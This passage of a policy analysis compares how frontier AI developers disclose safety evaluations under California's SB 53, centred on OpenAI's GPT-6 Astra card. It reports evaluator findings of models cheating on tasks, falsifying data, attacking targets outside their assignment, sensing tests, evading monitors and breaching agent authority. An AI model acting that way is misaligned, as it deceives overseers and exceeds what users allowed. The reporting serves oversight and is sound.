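OpenAI limited access by user as well as by date. The first Daybreak organisations got the model with its full cyber safeguards. Verified defenders can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue, in which the model refuses fewer requests. On tests requiring a working demonstration of a flaw, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks with standard access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Even with that setting, it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a more advanced set. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses.

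OpenAI also wrote that its framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use, given the model's cyber skill and "ability to act autonomously". Astra therefore did not raise the question disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was whether a model without proven autonomy needed such safeguards.

### Biology, chemistry and self-improvement

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Many test questions now trigger refusals, which makes a model look less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI therefore reported both the plain score and an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

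| Test | Threshold | Plain score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment matters in the third row, where Astra passes the threshold only if its refusals count. OpenAI considers two of the tests nearly or fully saturated and may retire them.

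The Critical level in biology concerns helping experts create new threats. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for this level, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting that each question in one test had a single right answer. The new set has four tests, three built on unpublished laboratory data. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. OpenAI described the three new thresholds as preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a score just under one of them would be weak evidence that a model is below the Critical level. Astra's closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

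OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement. The model solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which the company said was a meaningful improvement but still under its threshold. OpenAI cautioned that the model's success at improving a small training run does not show that it could run a large one. Axios reported OpenAI as saying that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. This is compatible with the rating, because AI systems can take over part of the work without matching a research engineer. But the card's section on self-improvement consists of test scores and does not discuss how much of Astra's development OpenAI had automated.

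### What outside evaluators added

METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher when those runs count as successes than when they count as failures.

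METR did not consider the figures robust. It had already warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest figure is in the usable range. Still, a model that cheats often enough to move its score from 11 hours to over 270 gives its developer reason to worry about both its abilities and its conduct. OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 tended to exceed its instructions is consistent with that.

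Because the rollout was staged, METR had time to publish its independent results in June, before the general release on 9 July. METR is not among the evaluators OpenAI names for Astra.

OpenAI printed four sets of outside findings on Astra's abilities or conduct in the card itself:

- **Irregular** supplied the cyber results above. OpenAI did not state how long it had the model.
- **SecureBio** recorded its highest score yet on the Virology Capabilities Test, 57.8 per cent after excluding refusals. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, against 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also turned away more harmless ones.
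- **Apollo Research** had three days. In a simulated research task Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **The UK AI Security Institute** tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment during a difficult simulated security exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it.

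Gray Swan also tested Astra's resistance to hidden instructions, and four unnamed companies tried to jailbreak it. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

Apollo warned readers not to take much comfort from the low rates it measured, because it had little time and Astra showed signs of knowing that it was being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to.

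On 28 September the UK institute published further results, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

OpenAI's main claim about Astra's conduct, made in both the card and the safety overview, was that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found that Astra went outside its scope more than four times as often. Both can be true, since OpenAI used different tests. In one of them, Astra never attacked a planted target that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 55.4 per cent of runs. Whether Astra would behave as the institute found outside a simulation is also uncertain. The institute noted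 in September that Astra often suspected its surroundings were simulated, and it could not yet tell how much this affected the model's choices.

The timing favoured OpenAI. Customers who read the card on 3 September saw the institute's test without GPT-5.6 Sol's result for comparison, which the institute published on 28 September. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to wait for its evaluators or to add their later findings. OpenAI edited the card on 29 September to add a new product, but as of 20 October its change log had no entry for the institute's new figures.

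### A card that keeps changing

OpenAI listed six changes to the Astra card in September. On 9 September, it rewrote parts of the alignment chapter and added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests did not prove that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. The card had lacked this warning for its first six days. The card also contains a sentence referring to the limits of this evidence, which OpenAI probably added in the same revision. The safety overview repeats the card's summary but still lacks that sentence, so it needs the same correction.

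On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and put their safety results in an appendix to the Astra card. This fits the merger clause and, unlike Google's links, keeps the new scores and the methods together. But a customer looking for Luna's report has to know that it is in the Astra card, which is dated 3 September.

OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity rather than Critical, and their scores support the lower rating. GPT-6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent and Luna scored zero on the set of recent flaws where Astra scored 31.5 per cent. OpenAI did not run the tests for Critical biological ability on Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Google had made a similar inference about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but OpenAI published Luna's scores, so readers can check the comparison.

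A week later OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents powered by Astra that work continuously on a user's behalf. The Act applies to models, so a new product built on an unchanged model probably needs no report. OpenAI's tests show why a report is still useful. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between an agent's first and last assignments from five to ten, moderate breaches of the agent's authority rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent of samples.

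### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release and no report

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September.

No customer is known to have used GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had not deployed it and owed no transparency report. The Act led OpenAI to publish hundreds of pages about models it judged safe enough to sell, but nothing about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged unsafe. The public learned of the failed tests from a newspaper. If OpenAI's staff used the model, any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use belongs in the company's confidential summaries to the state.

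If OpenAI later fixes the model and releases it, OpenAI will have to publish a report on the released version. The four summaries would cover that version, and the Act does not clearly require OpenAI to describe the tests that an earlier version failed.

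## How the documents compare, item by item

The table compares one major release from each of the five developers. Items 1 to 7 are the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish, and items 8 to 11 are the risk summaries required only of large ones. The OpenAI column covers GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's February card for GPT-5.3-Codex also lacked a means of contact and a list of languages.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | SpaceXAI: Grok 4.5 | Meta: Muse Spark |
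|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | System card, plus a short safety overview | One system card for two models | Nine-page model card with links to older documents | Model card, 22 pages at first | Standalone safety report of more than 150 pages |
| Date against release | Same day | Same day | Same month; no exact day in the card | Dated six days after | Dated 20 days after, though the launch post may have had short summaries |
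| Items 1–7: basic facts | No contact or languages; outputs and uses not listed | All present, but no list of languages | No contact or languages; restrictions mostly by link | No contact or languages; outputs vague | No list of languages or outputs; contact is one employee |
| Item 8: risk assessments | Biology and chemistry, cyberattack, self-improvement, the model's conduct | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, AI research, misalignment | Five areas, with most methods by link | Biology, chemistry and cyberattack | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
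| Item 9: results | A rating in each tracked area, with scores | A verdict against each threshold, with scores | A verdict in each area, with few scores | Scores and one verdict | Ratings before and after safeguards |
| Item 10: outside evaluators | Five named, four unnamed | About a dozen named | Nothing | Nothing on catastrophic risk | Two named, one unnamed |
| Item 11: other steps | Safeguards, internal controls, approval | Classifiers, access controls, security, review | One statement, with details by link | Refusal training, instructions, filters | Safeguards, monitoring, security, approval |
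| SB 53 named | No | Not in the introduction or risk chapters, which cite the FCF | No | No | Not in the summary sections |

None of the five documents lists the languages the model supports, and only Anthropic's and Meta's give a means of contact. xAI's eight-page card for Grok 4.20 included both, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. The developers seem to have kept the formats they already used and assumed that these would meet the Act's requirements.

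The documents differ most on item 10, which shows how much of the evidence comes from outside the developer. Google and SpaceXAI provided nothing on this for catastrophic risk, so a reader cannot tell whether outsiders tested these models. OpenAI and Anthropic named their main evaluators but gave working time for only some of them.

The verdicts under item 9 are hard to compare. Four of the companies reported scores on the Virology Capabilities Test or similar questions: 65.5 per cent for Grok 4.5, 57.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 56 for Mythos 5 and 49.7 for Muse Spark. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all treated their models as possibly able to give dangerous help with biological weapons. SpaceXAI, whose model had the highest score, called it "sub-threshold". The companies tested under different conditions and did not rely on this score alone. Still, Grok 4.5 may know the most about virology of the four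 models, although the verdicts alone would suggest it knows the least.

OpenAI and Anthropic published long cards on the day of release, so the work of writing a detailed document is a poor excuse for SpaceXAI and Meta publishing theirs later.

No developer appears to have published a standalone transparency report for SB 53. Meta's safety reports are the closest in form, but Meta organised them around its own framework and left out some basic facts. The Act does not require a label, so a statutory report could exist under another title, though a report that readers cannot recognise would hardly be clear and conspicuous. With no standalone report to examine, the arguments about merging depend partly on guesses about what one would look like.

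### Who else may owe a report

Other companies may have models above the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models exceeded it in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The article also interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

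In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) wrote that the chipmaker Nvidia was not developing any frontier models. Ten months after that document took effect, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra and described it as "frontier-scale" in the model card (NVIDIA, 2026). That description doesn't necessarily mean the model meets California's definition of a frontier model.

Nvidia published enough about Nemotron 3 Ultra for a rough estimate of whether its training reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, so reaching the threshold would take about 300 trillion tokens. xAI has described Grok's training data as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", so if Nvidia used a similar amount,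 its model is probably below the threshold. However, the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which also counts. Outsiders cannot make even this estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Muse Spark, because Google and Meta do not publish the number of active parameters.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's framework, is a standing policy, not a report on a particular release. Microsoft designed it to identify highly capable models without imposing requirements on less capable ones. SB 53 sets its threshold by computing power, so a Microsoft model could exceed it even if the company considered the model too weak to need the framework's assessments. Microsoft would then have to publish a report with very little to summarise under item 8. It is unclear whether Amazon has released a covered model or published a report for one.

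Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three leading Chinese developers, had not published safety frameworks by early June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies. The institute also urged Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full framework. Alibaba's revenue is far above SB 53's $500 million threshold, so if it has trained a frontier model, it must publish both a framework and the risk summaries. A company below the threshold would have to publish only the seven basic facts.

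Training compute would determine whether each of these companies must publish a report, but only the developer has that figure unless the Attorney General obtains it in an investigation.

### How outside reviewers judged the documents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents, including model cards, and surveyed the companies; five replied. Seven experts graded each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The two areas most relevant to release documents are "risk assessment", which covers tests of dangerous abilities and the use of outside testers, and "information sharing", which covers openness about models, incidents and policy.

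| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

OpenAI narrowly led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside evaluators. The reviewers found large gaps in xAI's evaluations, including no data on automated AI research and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI's April card was among the closest to the Act's list of items, so its low grade shows that meeting the list requires little.

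The index grades companies, and the panel could use survey answers and older reports as well as the latest card. This may be why Google matched OpenAI and Anthropic on risk assessment although its February card does not mention outside testing. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the release of Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It kept individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February.

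The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A verdict such as "not reached" in a system card means little to readers who cannot measure how far the model was from the threshold.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) covers eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, most of them from before SB 53 took effect. Saman Samadi, an independent researcher, examined whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to a decision to release. Samadi praised Meta's Muse Spark report for separating the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, but warned that its amount of detail could make readers confident before they understood the limits of the comparisons.

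Samadi did not consider linked documents inherently worse than one long report. Google's approach could even be clearer if readers could reliably find their way through the documents. That defence is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro, which Samadi studied, than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because much of the evidence linked for 3.1 Pro concerns the older model.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) discussed how California should implement SB 53. They argued that early rules risk locking in ineffective policies, while delay could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 offers a way to gather evidence in the meantime, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. They also identified several choices that will shape the law,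 including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

Checking is weakest for release documents. SB 53 does not require any state body to review transparency reports, and bloggers, watchdog groups and competitors have done most of the reading. Singer and colleagues wanted California to strengthen its evaluation system, which would help only if evaluators could access models as well as cards.

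Several contributors to the Carnegie report, which advised on how to implement the Act, have since gone to work for companies the Act regulates or for an agency that helps administer it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries of internal risk. The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its findings.

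John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compared the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey considered mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a reason to let companies choose their tests, but it doesn't justify letting them omit the languages a model supports.

### The case for merging

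*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the industry group Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53 before it became law, warning of duplicate reporting. The merger clause largely addresses that complaint, because a company that already writes a system card can add whatever the Act requires to that card.

Using a single document also avoids inconsistent accounts of the same model. A separate statutory report could easily go out of date, as OpenAI's short safety overview for GPT-6 Astra did after the company revised the system card.

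The saving in effort is small, though, because a company that can write a long card can also write eleven short entries, which would fit on two pages. The clause also has not ended duplication, since Anthropic still publishes a table of basic facts about each model on its Transparency Hub.

A better argument for merging is that it lets readers check a summary against the evidence, as they could with OpenAI's claim about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers of the detailed section in Anthropic's June card could also spot the mistake in its executive summary.

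However, a company can publish a detailed card whether or not the law lets it merge the transparency report into that card. Google and Meta put their fullest accounts in separate safety reports, and Google's short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on the same clause as Anthropic's long one. The amount of detail depends mainly on what the company is willing to disclose.

Merging the two documents may still affect when the detail appears. If the system card contains the statutory summaries, the whole card has to be ready by launch, at least on the ordinary reading of the deadline. With a separate report, a company could publish two pages at launch and the evidence only after customers have started using the model.

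### The case against merging

The main objection is that a long card makes required information hard to find. The clearest example is OpenAI's note about the safeguards rule, which appears deep in its February card. Samadi argued more generally that length can itself make reports opaque and that better documentation does not require longer reports.

A missing contact address is harder to spot in a long document, even one that readers can search. Developers could reply that the omission is a drafting mistake rather than a result of merging, and Google's nine-page card also lacks an address. But in a separate report with eleven numbered headings, both the company's own lawyers and outsiders would notice an empty entry immediately.

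Each company also uses a different format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed developers' documentation shortly before the Act took effect and described it as fragmented across platforms and inconsistent in structure, which kept policymakers, auditors and users from assessing safety claims reliably. The 2026 documents have the same problem, and SB 53's call for standardised reporting has not produced a shared set of headings.

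A separate report would not necessarily solve this. The Act has no template, so five companies could write five incompatible short reports, each with its own thresholds. The basic facts would be much easier to standardise than the verdicts. Nvidia's card for Nemotron 3 Ultra already has separate headings for the use case and the release date. Developers could keep the merged card and put an index of the eleven items at the front, with page references. That would meet most of the objection that the items are hard to find, without creating a second document.

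An index would also help readers tell which statements SB 53 requires, since most cards mix these with voluntary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both relied at least partly on policies that are not their designated frameworks for the Act. A reader who finds a broken promise in either company's card has to work out whether it was a legal commitment to know whether the company may have broken the law.

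Whether a passage is required or voluntary matters more for omissions than for false statements, because the Act's ban on false statements covers both kinds of passage. A company violates the Act if it drops a required summary from its next card, but not if it drops a voluntary test.

The last objection is that legal liability could make companies more guarded. ZwillGen, a law firm, warned that developers might have to update their model cards to meet the Act and that misleading statements could now lead to civil liability. OpenAI's experience gives lawyers a reason for caution, because the Midas Project used the company's own note and rating against it and would have had less evidence if OpenAI had published less.

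There is little evidence so far that this has happened. OpenAI's September card still included unflattering findings about how hard Astra is to monitor. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon was far longer than its February card. SpaceXAI dropped the sabotage audit that xAI had published in April, but nothing connects that decision with the Act. Google was already publishing short cards for upgrades before the Act.

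Separating the documents would not remove the risk either, because the ban on misleading statements would still cover the voluntary card. A cautious company can protect itself better by saying less in either document. A bare statement that a model is below an undisclosed threshold satisfies much of item 9 and would be hard to disprove. This weakness comes from the Act's request for summaries, so it would remain if the legislature repealed the merger clause.

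### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

New York and Illinois also require transparency reports from frontier developers, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Tam explained in *United States* that the Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

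A developer would want to use one system card in all three states. It can do so safely only if New York and Illinois also accept the required information inside a larger document, and it is uncertain whether either state's law has an equivalent of California's merger clause. Without such a clause, a developer could still publish the same card in that state, but it would have no guarantee that the card's form was acceptable.

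The three states differ more clearly on outside scrutiny:

- **California** asks a large developer to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, which can be not at all.
- **New York** has the same approach in the final version of its law, after legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation.
- **Illinois** makes outside scrutiny compulsory.

This comparison comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The study refers to third-party evaluations in all three states, while Mondaq and Tam describe the Illinois duty as an audit. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own rules may never test the model, so the Illinois requirement could leave item 10 as thin as it is now. But auditors would need to know which statements in a card the developer made to comply with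 the law, and that would give developers a reason to label them.

Congress may adopt California's approach to merging the documents. According to ConductAtlas, the bill H.R. 8094 would require the Federal Trade Commission to let companies comply with some or all of the disclosure rules through a system card or model card. In November, Tam wrote that Congress had not passed any of the pending proposals for mandatory rules on frontier AI.

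In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 provides for a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". The two laws do not appear to change what SB 53 requires at release, and SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire an auditor. They could make it easier for a developer to find a credible outside reviewer to name under item 10.

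California does not appear to have amended the duty to publish a report at release or issued public guidance on how a merged card should meet it. The Department of Technology's upcoming recommendations on the Act's definitions may help settle who has to publish a report. Setting a format for the report, or requiring an index in a merged card, would probably take new legislation.
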